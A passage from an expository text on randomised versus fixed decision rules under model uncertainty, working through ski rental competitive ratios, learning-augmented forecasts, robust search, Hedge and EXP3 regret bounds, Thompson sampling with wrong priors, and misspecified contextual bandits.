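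Each possible number of days $x$ is a model, and the ambiguity set contains all of them. A skier who minimised her worst-case cost would buy on the first morning, because every other rule can cost more than €$B$. Minimising the largest regret does not single out one fixed rule, because all those that buy by day $B$ have the same largest regret, €$(B-1)$. Computer scientists divide the cost by what the skier would have paid with hindsight, which is the smaller of $x$ and $B$. The largest value of this ratio over all durations is the rule's competitive ratio.

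### The best fixed rule

A fixed rule names a day $i$ on which to buy if the skier is still skiing. It costs $x$ if the season ends before day $i$, and $i-1+B$ otherwise. The worst case is a season that ends on day $i$, just after she has paid for the skis. The competitive ratio is therefore

$$\frac{i-1+B}{\min(i,B)}=\begin{cases}1+\dfrac{B-1}{i} & \text{if } i\le B,\\[2mm] 1+\dfrac{i-1}{B} & \text{if } i>B.\end{cases}$$

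The first expression falls and the second rises as $i$ increases. The best choice is to buy on day $B$, which gives a ratio of $2-1/B$. If skis cost ten days' rent, a skier who rents for nine days and buys on the tenth never pays more than 1.9 times the least she could have paid had she known how long she would ski.

Randomising can still help when intermediate purchase days are available, whereas intermediate corrections made it useless in robust control. The cost is not convex in the purchase day, because it drops abruptly once that day falls after the end of the season.

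### Two days' rent

When skis cost €2, the whole problem fits in a small table.

| Rule | Cost if she skis one day | Cost if she skis longer | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Buy on day one | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Buy on day two | 1 | 3 | 3/2 |
| Day one with probability 1/3, otherwise day two | 4/3 | 8/3 | 4/3 |

If she buys on day one with probability $q$ and on day two otherwise, her expected cost is $2q+(1-q)=1+q$ for a one-day season and $2q+3(1-q)=3-q$ for a longer one. Dividing by the hindsight costs and setting the ratios equal gives

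$$1+q=\frac{3-q}{2},$$

so $q=1/3$, and the ratio is 4/3 whatever the duration.

No other lottery does better. Suppose the season lasts one day with probability 1/3 and 100 days with probability 2/3. Buying on day one then has an average ratio of $\tfrac13\cdot2+\tfrac23\cdot1=\tfrac43$, and buying on day two has $\tfrac13\cdot1+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac32=\tfrac43$. Waiting longer gives a higher average. Since every fixed rule averages at least 4/3, so does every lottery over fixed rules.

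### The randomised rule for any price

The same approach works for higher prices. Let $p_i$ be the probability of buying on the morning of day $i$. If the season lasts $x$ days instead of $x-1$, the skier pays an extra €$B$ if she buys on day $x$, and an extra €1 if she has still not bought by then. The hindsight cost also rises by €1 a day until day $B$. To keep the ratio at a constant $c$, the odds must satisfy

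$$Bp_x+\sum_{i>x}p_i=c\qquad\text{for }x=1,\dots,B,$$

with no probability of buying after day $B$. Subtracting the equations for neighbouring days gives

$$p_{x+1}=\frac{B}{B-1}\,p_x.$$

The probability of buying thus grows by the same factor each day. Because the probabilities must add up to one,

$$c=\frac{1}{1-(1-1/B)^B},$$

which tends to $e/(e-1)\approx1.58$ as $B$ grows.

Karlin, Manasse and colleagues derived a rule of this kind in *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems* (1990). It applies to computers with several processors, which must decide how long to keep updating a copy of shared data that another processor may no longer need. They count costs slightly differently, but their ratio has the same limit, and they prove that no randomised rule can improve on it.

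Even one coin toss achieves part of the gain. *Competitive Analysis*, a set of MIT recitation notes from 2006, considers a skier who tosses a weighted coin to choose between buying on day $B/2$ and on day $B$. The table shows the ratios with the best weights.

| Price in days' rent | Best fixed rule | One coin toss | Best randomised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 1.70 | 1.54 |
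| 100 | 1.99 | 1.79 | 1.58 |

The lower ratios are averages over the random draw. With a price of ten days' rent, the best randomised rule buys on the first morning about 6 per cent of the time. If it does and the season ends that evening, the skier has paid ten times the hindsight cost, whereas the best fixed rule never costs more than 1.9 times as much. Against an opponent who sees the draw, no rule can guarantee a ratio below about 2 when $B$ is large.

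### Known durations and stray signals

If the skier knows the probability of each duration, she doesn't need to randomise. Karlin and colleagues prove that some fixed rule then has an expected cost of at most about 1.58 times the expected hindsight cost. The randomised rule meets this limit for every duration, so it also meets it on average. With known probabilities, some fixed rule has an expected cost no higher than that of the randomised rule.

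They had noticed that the durations in their problem varied greatly between computer programs but little within a program, which suggests learning the distribution from past cases. The simplest version uses the last duration as the forecast for the next. If the last duration was short, the computer waits as long as the best fixed rule would, and if it was long, the computer acts almost at once. Over a long series of cases, the total loss is at most about three times what it would be with hindsight, even if an opponent who knows the rule chooses the durations.

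A signal during the season can also remove much of the benefit of randomising. In *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals*, Cardas, Perotin and Simon (2026) suppose that the skier can buy at any moment and that exactly one signal arrives, at a moment equally likely to fall anywhere in the season. The best fixed rule then has a ratio of about 1.478, and the best randomised rule about 1.438. Without the signal, the ratios are 2 and 1.58.

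A simple fixed rule comes close to these ratios, at about 1.489. If skis cost 100 days' rent, a skier who sees the signal before about day 12 never buys, and one who sees it between days 12 and 37 waits until day 100. If she has seen no signal by day 37, she buys at once. The signal is more likely to come early in a short season, but its timing also varies by chance. The purchase day therefore varies too, so randomising the decision as well helps less.

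### A forecast that may be wrong

Suppose the skier has a forecast $y$ of the number of days she will ski, but does not know how reliable it is. She could trust it completely, buying at once if $y$ is at least $B$ and otherwise renting throughout. If the forecast is right, she spends as little as possible. If it is wrong, she pays at most one extra euro for each day of error, but the ratio of her spending to the minimum possible has no limit, because after a forecast below $B$ she keeps renting however long the season lasts.

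Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024) therefore use two measures of a rule in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a corrected version of their 2018 conference paper. A rule's *consistency* is its largest ratio when the forecast is right, and its *robustness* is its largest ratio across all forecasts and durations, with lower values better for both.

Their fixed rule uses a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, where lower values mean more trust in the forecast. The skier buys on day $\lambda B$ if the forecast is at least $B$, and on day $B/\lambda$ otherwise, with both days rounded up. The rule guarantees a consistency of $1+\lambda$ and a robustness of $1+1/\lambda$. For example, with $B=100$ and $\lambda=0.5$, a skier with a long forecast buys on day 50 and pays €149. This is 1.49 times the hindsight cost if the forecast is right, and 2.98 times if the season ends on day 50.

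Their randomised rule changes the last possible purchase day in the same way, but rounds down after a long forecast. It keeps the daily growth in the odds from the rule without a forecast. Its bounds are

$$\text{consistency}\le\frac{\lambda}{1-e^{-\lambda}},\qquad \text{robustness}\le\frac{1+1/B}{1-e^{-(\lambda-1/B)}},$$

for $\lambda$ between $1/B$ and 1. The 2018 version left out the $1/B$ in the numerator of the second bound, which makes little difference when $B$ is large. The table compares the two rules for large $B$.

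| Robustness | Consistency of fixed rule | Consistency of randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | not attainable | 1.58 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.12 |

A skier who is willing to risk paying three times the lowest possible cost in hindsight can randomise the decision and pay at most 22 per cent more than that cost if the forecast is correct. Without randomising, the limit is 50 per cent.

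*Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) proves that neither trade-off can be improved for large $B$. For fixed rules, the reason is that a skier who wants to pay at most $(1+\lambda)B$ when a forecast of a very long season is right must buy by about day $\lambda B$. If the season ends that day, she pays about $(1+\lambda)B$ instead of $\lambda B$, a ratio of $1+1/\lambda$.

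For randomised rules, they use the fact that expected cost is linear in the purchase probabilities. Each duration sets a linear limit on those probabilities, and the correct forecast sets one more. Solving the resulting linear programme shows that a rule with robustness $\gamma$ has a consistency of at least

$$\gamma\log\Big(1+\frac{1}{\gamma-1}\Big),$$

which matches the last column of the table.

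### Better rules for particular forecasts

These limits are for the worst-case forecast. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Li, Christianson and Li, 2025) shows that for other forecasts, the 2018 rules are needlessly cautious or risky. If $B=100$ and the forecast is 60 days, the fixed rule with $\lambda=0.5$ waits until day 200 to buy. Buying on day 100 is just as good if the forecast is right, because the season ends before then, and it limits the ratio to 1.99 instead of 2.99 if the forecast is wrong.

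With a forecast of 110 days, the skier buys on day 50 under the 2018 rule and on day 111 under Li and colleagues' rule. If the forecast is right, she never buys under their rule and pays €110, which is 1.1 times the hindsight cost. At worst she pays 2.1 times the hindsight cost, so she also does better than under the 2018 rule when the forecast is badly wrong. With these values of $B$ and $\lambda$, Li and colleagues recommend buying the day after the forecast end for any forecast from 100 to 149 days.

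This plan is sensitive to small errors. If the season lasts 111 days instead of 110, the skier buys skis, uses them for only one day and pays €210. Li and colleagues acknowledge that rules with an optimal trade-off can be brittle in this way, and they design more tolerant rules for the related problem of selling at the best price.

For randomised rules, the researchers compute the best purchase probabilities separately for each forecast. They tested the resulting rule on records of a smartphone's idle periods, using artificial forecasts with small or large errors. It had lower average ratios than the 2018 randomised rule and the classic rule without forecasts, but trusting the forecast completely worked even better when the errors were small.

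### Forecasts that give probabilities

A forecast given as a single number leaves out how uncertain it is. Kim and Fan (2026), in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, give the example of skis that cost €3 to buy or €1 a day to rent, and a season that lasts one day with probability 0.8 and five days with probability 0.2. Renting throughout costs €1.80 on average, compared with €3 for buying at once. Renting on the first day and buying on the second costs €1.60 on average, because a season that reaches day two is certain to last until day five.

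*Learning-Augmented Ski Rental with Discrete Distributions* (2025) updates the probabilities each day and compares the expected remaining rent with the price. In this example, the comparison also favours renting on day one and buying on day two. But on its own it leaves out the option of waiting one more day before deciding. If the longer season lasted 100 days, the expected rent on day one would be €20.80, well above the €3 price, so the comparison would favour buying at once, even though waiting until day two would cost only €1.60 on average.

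Kim and Fan protect against a wrong forecast distribution by limiting the purchase day. They find the best day under the forecast and, if it falls outside the range from $\lambda B$ to $B/\lambda$, move it into that range. They also derive a randomised rule that minimises expected cost under the forecast while keeping the ratio below a chosen limit for every duration. In their simulations, their methods improved consistency by roughly 5 to 20 per cent over adapted versions of the 2018 rules at the same robustness.

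Randomising helps much less if the aim is to match the best policy for the true distribution, rather than the best choice in hindsight. Cui and Dinitz (2026), in *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, use a fixed rule that buys $\sqrt B$ days later than the forecast recommends, where $B$ is the price of skis in days' rent. If $B$ is 100, the delay is ten days. This avoids a wasted purchase when the season runs a day or two longer than forecast.

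Their rule also sets an earlier deadline if the forecast gives very little probability to longer seasons. If $\eta$ is the average number of days by which probability must move to turn the forecast into the truth, the expected extra cost is at most of the order of

$$\min\big\{\sqrt B\,\max(\eta,1),\;B\log B\big\}.$$

Cui and Dinitz prove that no rule, fixed or randomised, can keep its loss below order $\sqrt B\max(\eta,1)$ for all errors. They also show that any rule whose loss is of order $\sqrt B$ when the forecast is exact must risk a loss of order $B\log B$ when the forecast is very wrong. Randomising can therefore improve these bounds by at most a constant factor.

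### Searching for the best offer

Someone selling a house also has to decide when to stop, but the unknown is how good future offers will be. *Robust Sequential Search* (Schlag and Zapechelnyuk, 2020) studies a searcher who starts with an offer worth $x_0$ and may draw another in each period. The offers come independently from an unknown distribution. The searcher can always return to an earlier offer, but waiting one period multiplies its value by a discount factor $\delta$ below 1.

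A searcher who plans for the worst case takes the first offer, because a better one might never arrive. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk instead divide a rule's expected payoff by the best expected payoff available to someone who knows the distribution. They score the rule by the smallest such ratio over all distributions and all points in the search, so here a higher score is better.

They prove that no fixed rule has a higher guarantee than refusing to search. Someone who follows a fixed rule of searching until something better arrives may search forever and earn nothing. Stopping after ten poor offers avoids this, but an excellent offer might have been very likely in the next period. If the highest possible offer is $\bar x$, the best guarantee for fixed rules is $x_0/(\delta\bar x)$, which can be close to zero.

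A randomised rule does much better. Suppose first that offers above $x_0$ can have only one value, which is unknown and may be arbitrarily high. The searcher accepts such an offer immediately, and before it arrives stops in each period with probability

$$q=\frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

With $\delta=0.9$, this is 1/11. If nothing better ever arrives, the expected payoff is

$$\frac{q}{1-\delta(1-q)}\,x_0=\frac{x_0}{2},$$

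half of what stopping at once would yield. If there is a rare but enormous offer, the risk of stopping too early also costs at most half of the best payoff. The rule therefore guarantees one half.

If offers can take any values, the searcher can no longer conclude from a high offer that the search is over, because an even higher one may follow. Stopping with the same probability whatever the best offer so far now guarantees only a quarter of the payoff, because the searcher may lose half by stopping before an enormous offer arrives and half of the rest by continuing after it arrives.

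A known upper limit on offers raises the guarantee considerably. If $r=x_0/\bar x$ is at least about 1/89 and the discount factor is not too low, the best guarantee is

$$\frac12+\frac18\Big(r+\sqrt{r(r+8)}\Big).$$

Suppose a seller has an offer of €100,000 and knows that no offer will exceed €600,000, and $\delta$ is 0.9. The best fixed rule guarantees 19 per cent of the best payoff, while the best randomised rule guarantees two thirds. Under the randomised rule, the seller accepts the initial offer with probability 1/6 in each period. The probability of accepting rises to about 74 per cent once the seller has an offer of €300,000, and to 100 per cent at €400,000.

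Schlag and Zapechelnyuk note that rules which maximise expected payoff under a prior are almost always fixed, so they cannot offer these guarantees. They are still no worse for a seller who has good reason to trust the prior. Even when the model is known, though, randomised stopping rules can be easier to compute than fixed ones. Guan studies rules for financial options that stop according to a weighted sum of market indicators (*Randomized Decision Making in Stochastic Control and Revenue Management*, 2024). Under mild conditions, using that sum to set a probability of stopping cannot improve the best attainable payoff, but it replaces an abrupt yes-or-no choice with a smooth function that is easier to optimise.

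The search guarantees also depend on the seller keeping to the original odds. When a better offer arrives, the seller is in the same position as someone starting with that offer, and the formula would give that person a higher guarantee and different odds. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk do not allow the seller to switch to the new odds, and leave open whether there are good rules that would allow it.

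## Learning from outcomes when every model may be wrong

The house seller stops once, but many decisions recur. A decision-maker who sees how earlier decisions turned out can learn which model to follow. Bayesian updating is one way to learn, but it led the farmer to stop covering a crop that was worth covering.

Another approach does not assume that any model is true. It treats each model as an adviser who recommends an action for each decision, and aims for a total loss close to that of the best adviser in hindsight. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) introduces the problem with a gambler who keeps losing on horse races and decides to let his friends bet for him. He wants to divide his money among them so that he ends the season nearly as well off as if he had given it all to the luckiest friend.

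Suppose there are $N$ advisers and $T$ rounds, and that following adviser $i$ in round $t$ costs $\ell_{i,t}$, a number between 0 and 1. If $L_i$ is the adviser's total loss and $L$ the decision-maker's, the regret is

$$L-\min_i L_i.$$

Regret here compares the decision-maker with the best single adviser, who may still be far from the best possible rule.

### Why fixed rules fail

A predictor must answer 0 or 1 in each round and has two advisers, one who always says 0 and one who always says 1. If the predictor uses a deterministic rule, an opponent who knows the rule can work out each answer from the previous rounds and make the other number correct. After 10,000 rounds, the predictor has been wrong 10,000 times. Exactly one adviser was right in each round, so the better of the two was wrong at most 5,000 times. The predictor's regret, the number of errors it made beyond those of the better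 adviser, is therefore at least 5,000.

The opponent can even write down the whole sequence in advance by simulating the rule, since a fixed rule always reacts in the same way. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) gives a similar construction for any number of actions, again with a regret of at least half the number of rounds. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) calls this Cover's impossibility result.

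The predictor also has to change the odds of its random choices as it sees outcomes. If it tossed a fair coin in every round, it would be wrong about 5,000 times on any sequence, including one on which an adviser is always right.

### Hedge

Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm changes them by reducing the weight of advisers who make mistakes. Freund and Schapire extended it to any bounded loss and called the result Hedge. It has four steps:

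1. Give each adviser a starting weight, which can be $1/N$ if there is no reason to favour anyone.
2. In each round, draw an adviser with probability proportional to the current weights and follow the advice.
3. Once the outcome is known, work out what every adviser's recommendation would have cost.
4. Multiply adviser $i$'s weight by $e^{-\eta\ell_{i,t}}$, where the learning rate $\eta$ is a positive number, and return to step 2.

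For yes-or-no predictions, this is the randomised weighted majority rule. The non-random version always gives the answer with more total weight, so the opponent in the example above can make it wrong every time.

The proof of the regret bound estimates the total weight at the end in two ways. Let $\bar\ell_t$ be the expected loss in round $t$ under the current odds. By a standard inequality of Hoeffding's, the total weight after the round is at most $e^{-\eta\bar\ell_t+\eta^2/8}$ times what it was before. The total starts at 1 and always includes the best adviser's own weight, which ends at $e^{-\eta L_i}/N$. Therefore

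$$-\ln N-\eta L_i\ \le\ -\eta L+\frac{\eta^2T}{8},\qquad\text{so}\qquad L-L_i\ \le\ \frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A high learning rate shrinks the first term and a low one shrinks the second. The best compromise is $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, which gives

$$L-\min_iL_i\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac T2\ln N},$$

the form in which *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) states the bound. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) use a simpler argument that gives twice as much.

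With two advisers and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 59, compared with at least 5,000 for any fixed rule. The learning rate is then about 0.024, so the odds move slowly. Hedge still has a 24 per cent chance of following an adviser who has made 50 more mistakes than the other, but the chance is below 1 per cent when the gap is 200. The bound grows slowly with the number of advisers, reaching 186 with a thousand.

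No rule can do much better in the worst case. If a fair coin determines the outcomes, every predictor is wrong 5,000 times on average, but the luckier of the two constant advisers is wrong only about 4,960 times, so no rule can guarantee a regret below about 40. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm can improve on the rate $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. Regret can be much lower on easier sequences. For example, Freund and Schapire's bounds imply that if the decision-maker knows beforehand that the better of two advisers will make at most 100 mistakes, a higher learning rate keeps the regret below 13.

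The opponent may know the weights but must fix each round's losses before the draw, as with the urn bets. The bound applies to the average over the draws. If the outcomes are fixed in advance, the actual number of mistakes in 10,000 rounds has a standard deviation of at most 50.

Hedge would have helped the farmer because it scores each model by the cost of following its advice. Over 100 nights with 30 frosts, following the low-frost model and leaving the crop uncovered costs €300, while following the high-frost model and covering it costs €200. With a learning rate chosen for 100 nights, Hedge ends up giving the high-frost model about 10 times as much weight as the low-frost model, whereas the posterior put almost all its weight on the low-frost model. The farmer's expected total cost is at most €259, whichever nights the 30 frosts fall on.

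### When an average can replace the coin

A predictor who may give fractional answers does not need to randomise. If Hedge would follow the adviser who says 1 with probability 0.76, the predictor can answer 0.76. When the loss is the absolute error and the outcome is 1, this answer has a loss of 0.24, the same as the expected loss of the random draw. The bound of 59 still holds, and the opponent gains nothing by knowing the answer in advance. For any convex loss, the averaged answer's loss is at most the expected loss of the draw, by Jensen's inequality.

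Averaging has a further advantage for some losses. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) states that averaging the predictions of $N$ advisers with exponential weights has a regret of at most $(\ln N)/\eta$ if $e^{-\eta\ell}$ is a concave function of the prediction. Squared error meets this condition with $\eta=1/2$ when predictions and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so the regret with two advisers is at most 1.4, however many rounds there are.

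The farmer can't do this if the only choices are to cover the whole crop or leave it uncovered. If the farmer could cover part of the field at a proportionate cost, they could divide it according to the weights instead of tossing a coin.

*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) points out that the weights behave much like Bayesian probabilities. If an adviser's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and the learning rate is 1, step 4 multiplies its weight by that probability, as Bayes' rule does. With a lower learning rate, step 4 gives the slower updating that Grünwald and van Ommen recommend.

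Ordinary Bayesian averaging therefore has a guarantee that doesn't depend on any model being true. If $N$ models start with equal weights, the total logarithmic loss of the averaged forecasts is within $\ln N$ of the best model's on every sequence. The farmer had this guarantee too, but it covered only the logarithmic score, not the cost of frost.

### Seeing only the outcome of the chosen action

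Using Hedge requires knowing the loss that every recommendation would have caused. The farmer can work this out from the night's weather, but a doctor who gives a patient one drug doesn't find out how the other would have worked. Problems in which we see only the outcome of the chosen action are called bandit problems, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), and the actions are called arms.

EXP3, which stands for exponential weights for exploration and exploitation, adapts Hedge to this setting. It draws an arm with known odds, observes that arm's loss and estimates the losses of all $K$ arms:

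$$\tilde\ell_{i,t}=\begin{cases}\ell_{i,t}/p_{i,t} & \text{if it drew arm } i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

It then updates the weights as Hedge does, using the estimates in place of the losses. Suppose an arm with a loss of 0.6 has a 10 per cent chance of being chosen. Its estimated loss is 6 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so the estimates average to the true loss of 0.6 even though each one is far off.

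This extra noise raises the regret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a bound of

$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta TK}{2},\qquad\text{which is}\qquad \sqrt{2TK\ln K}$$

for the best fixed learning rate. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 167. They also prove that no rule can guarantee less than $\sqrt{TK}/20$, so the number of arms now matters much more than the number of advisers did under Hedge.

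Suppose Alice treats 10,000 patients in turn, choosing between the full dose and the rival drug for each. Her lottery with odds of 3/8 and 5/8 guarantees 5,500 recoveries on average, but it yields no more than that even if the drug always works as it did in Pennsylvania. In that case the full dose alone would cure 8,000 patients, so EXP3, which learns from each outcome, would cure at least 7,833 on average, or at least 2,333 more than the lottery. If conditions instead change from patient to patient in any pattern, one of the two drugs would still have cured at least 5,500 if given to everyone, so EXP3 would cure at least 5,333 on average. That is 167 fewer than the lottery guarantees.

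A single run can go considerably worse than the average, because the estimate for an arm with a tiny chance of being chosen is occasionally enormous. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a variant, EXP3.P, that keeps every arm's chance above a minimum and adjusts the estimates. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, its regret stays below about 1,400 with 95 per cent probability.

Regret is also less informative when the opponent reacts to earlier choices. Suppose a shop tries a high price once and all its customers leave for good. Every later price earns nothing, so the shop's regret is almost zero, even though a different first price would have kept the customers. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) therefore compares the learner's results with those it would have had if it had followed another policy from the start.

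### Hedging and gathering information

Randomising keeps the decision-maker's next choice unpredictable under both Hedge and EXP3. Under Hedge, that is its only purpose, because the decision-maker sees every adviser's loss whichever adviser is drawn. Under EXP3, the draw also determines which adviser's loss the decision-maker sees.

A learner who only needs information can get it without a coin. If each arm pays between 0 and 1 with a fixed but unknown average, the learner can use an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. One version described by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi chooses, in round $t$, the arm with the highest value of

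$$\bar x_i+\sqrt{\frac{3\ln t}{2s_i}},$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the arm's average payoff so far and $s_i$ the number of times the learner has tried it. Arms that the learner has rarely tried get a large bonus, so the rule keeps returning to them until it has good evidence against them. This approach is known as optimism in the face of uncertainty.

If Alice's conditions never change and the full dose cures 80 per cent of patients against the rival's 40, UCB's regret is at most 141 over 10,000 patients and 210 over a million. The bounds for EXP3 are 167 and 1,665. But UCB's guarantee holds only if the averages stay the same. Because UCB is a fixed rule, an opponent who knows it can predict each choice and make the regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* notes that guarantees against an opponent also hold for arms with fixed averages,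 but not the other way round.

### Thompson sampling with a wrong prior

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, randomises mainly to gain information. In each round it draws one model from the posterior and takes the action that is best under that model. If the posterior puts probability 0.7 on the models that favour a certain drug, the next patient receives that drug with probability 0.7.

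If the prior is correct, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as a randomised one, but computing the best policy is usually impractical. Thompson sampling, which randomises, is simple and loses little when measured by the expected number of wrong choices. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (2026) proves that if the arms are independent, this number is at most twice that of any other policy.

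Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, ask how much it loses when the prior is wrong. Their measure of the error is the total-variation distance $\varepsilon$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. If the arms' average payoffs never differ by more than $B$, using the wrong prior for $H$ rounds changes the expected total payoff by at most

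$$2H^2\varepsilon B.$$

The proof adds up the error over the rounds. Given the same history, the two versions' action probabilities differ by no more than their posteriors do. Averaged over histories, the posteriors differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. Over $H$ rounds, the two versions can therefore produce different histories with probability at most $2H\varepsilon$, and the loss from a different history is at most $HB$.

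Suppose a news website recommends ten articles to each visitor and counts clicks. If the prior is off by 0.01, the website loses at most 2 clicks per visitor on average. With 50 recommendations the bound is 50 clicks, which is uninformative because a visitor can't click more than 50 recommendations. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the loss does grow with $H^2$, the square of the number of recommendations, for some priors when there are many more arms than rounds, so a better proof would not remove this growth from the bound.

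The argument relies on actions changing gradually with the posterior. Some Bayesian rules lack this property. For example, a rule that chooses a particular arm whenever the prior gives it any chance of being best can change its behaviour completely after a tiny change in the prior. More optimism can also make a learner more sensitive to a wrong prior. A more optimistic version of Thompson sampling, which draws $k$ models and chooses the arm with the highest payoff in any of them, has a bound $k$ times as large, and for some priors it loses about that much.

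### When none of the models is true

These results still assume that the true environment comes from a prior close to the learner's. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies Thompson sampling when every model is wrong. In one application, a firm learns about demand while setting prices. The firm considers a high-demand and a low-demand model, and both are wrong about how strongly customers react to price.

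The figures below are invented to fit their set-up. In both cases the high-demand model recommends a price of €6 and the low-demand model recommends €4.

| Customers' sensitivity to price | Price | High-demand model predicts | Low-demand model predicts | Actual average sales | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher than both models assume | €6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | €18 |
| Higher than both models assume | €4 | 8 | 4 | 7 | €28 |
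| Lower than both models assume | €6 | 12 | 4 | 9 | €54 |
| Lower than both models assume | €4 | 16 | 8 | 11 | €44 |

If customers are more sensitive to price than the models assume, each price produces evidence against the model that recommended it. At €6 the firm sells 3 units, which is closer to the low-demand prediction, so it moves towards €4. At €4 it sells 7, which is closer to the high-demand prediction, so it moves back towards €6. Dai and colleagues call this pattern self-defeating and prove that the posterior never settles. With these figures, the firm charges each price half the time in the long run and earns €23 on average, €5 less than if it always charged €4.

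If customers are less sensitive to price than the models assume, sales at each price support the model that led the firm to choose it. The firm eventually settles on one price for good, and early luck determines which one. If it settles on €4, it loses €10 in every later period without finding out.

In a third pattern, one model fits better at both prices. The posterior then concentrates on that model, whether or not that model's optimal price is the better one.

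Randomisation does not cause these failures. Dai and colleagues show that the pattern depends on the models and the truth, and that other posterior-based rules produce the same pattern if they keep trying every action. They also credit the economist Yaw Nyarko with showing in 1991 that a monopolist with a wrong model of demand can alternate between prices forever.

EXP3 avoids the problem by choosing prices from past revenue alone, without using either model. In the first case, if revenue always lies between 0 and €60, EXP3 earns at most about €1 less per period over 10,000 periods than always charging €4 would. But it must learn about each price separately. With 100 possible prices, the bound rises to €18 per period, which is so weak that it guarantees very little. A firm with many possible actions needs some model to apply what it learns about one action to others.

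### Using a model without trusting it

Contextual bandits are problems in which the learner sees some information before each choice, such as a patient's age and symptoms. A statistical model then predicts the loss from each action. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, propose an algorithm called SquareCB that turns these predictions into odds. If action $b$ has the lowest predicted loss $\hat y_b$, every other action $a$ gets probability

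$$p_a=\frac{1}{K+\gamma(\hat y_a-\hat y_b)},$$

and $b$ gets the rest. The number $\gamma$ sets how strongly the odds favour the action that looks best. With three actions, predicted losses of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.50, and $\gamma=100$, the probabilities are about 84, 13 and 3 per cent.

Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, explain these odds as a near-solution to a game played in each round. Nature picks the true losses $\theta$ and the best action $a^*$, while the learner picks the odds $p$ that solve

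$$\min_p\max_{\theta,a^*}\Big\{\sum_ap_a\theta_a-\theta_{a^*}-\frac\gamma4\sum_ap_a(\hat y_a-\theta_a)^2\Big\}.$$

The first two terms are the learner's regret. The last term penalises nature for making the predictions wrong, much as robust control penalises disturbances. The penalty for each action is proportional to how often the learner takes it. If the learner never took some action, nature could make that action arbitrarily good without penalty, and the regret would have no limit. Here randomising both hedges against wrong predictions and gathers the data to correct them.

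Misspecification still has a price. Suppose the model predicts losses as a linear function of $d$ features of the action, and that even the best such function has a typical error of $\varepsilon$. Apart from constants and logarithms, Foster and colleagues guarantee a regret of

$$d\sqrt T+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T.$$

With 25 features and an error of 0.01, the first term is 0.025 per round after a million rounds and keeps falling, while the second stays at 0.05 however many rounds follow. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can avoid a loss of this order.

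The learner does not need to know $\varepsilon$. Foster and colleagues run several copies of their algorithm, each tuned to a different level of error, and use a bandit algorithm to choose which copy to follow in each round, with the copies as the advisers. Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, obtain similar guarantees without this extra layer. Their algorithms return to a safe policy when evidence suggests that misspecification is raising the regret.

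### Randomised exploration or fixed optimism

When no opponent is exploiting the learner's predictability, whether a coin or an optimistic fixed rule works better depends on the problem. Randomising often has a practical advantage in long sequences of decisions. Osband and Van Roy (2017) argue in *On Optimistic versus Randomized Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that good optimistic rules probably exist for such problems but would take too much computation. Practical optimistic rules add a separate bonus at every step. If a route has 100 stages, each independently uncertain by one minute, these rules in effect assume that every stage will go well and allow for a saving of 100 minutes. In a random draw, good and bad surprises partly cancel, so the total typically varies by about 10 minutes, which is the actual uncertainty about the route.

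The benefit of randomising depends on the probabilities used. Foster and Rakhlin note that when the learner has a large and varied collection of models, both UCB and Thompson sampling can have regret proportional to the number of models. Under SquareCB, regret grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number.

In linear bandits, an action's average payoff is a linear function of its features. *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)* (Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke, 2025) proves that Thompson sampling matches the regret of optimistic rules in this setting, up to constants, if the set of actions is smoothly curved like a ball. A small change in the sampled model then changes the action slightly, so the learner keeps gaining information in useful directions. Earlier proofs required exaggerating the posterior's uncertainty, which made the regret bound grow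 faster with the number of features.

Thompson sampling can fail when one action pays less than the best one and provides no new information. Suppose one arm has a known, mediocre payoff, and a better arm has had bad luck, so its estimated payoff is three standard errors below the known one. Thompson sampling then tries the better arm only about once in 740 rounds, and learns nothing more about it in between. An optimistic rule, which adds a bonus to each uncertain estimate and picks the highest total, would try the better arm immediately if the bonus were more than three standard errors.

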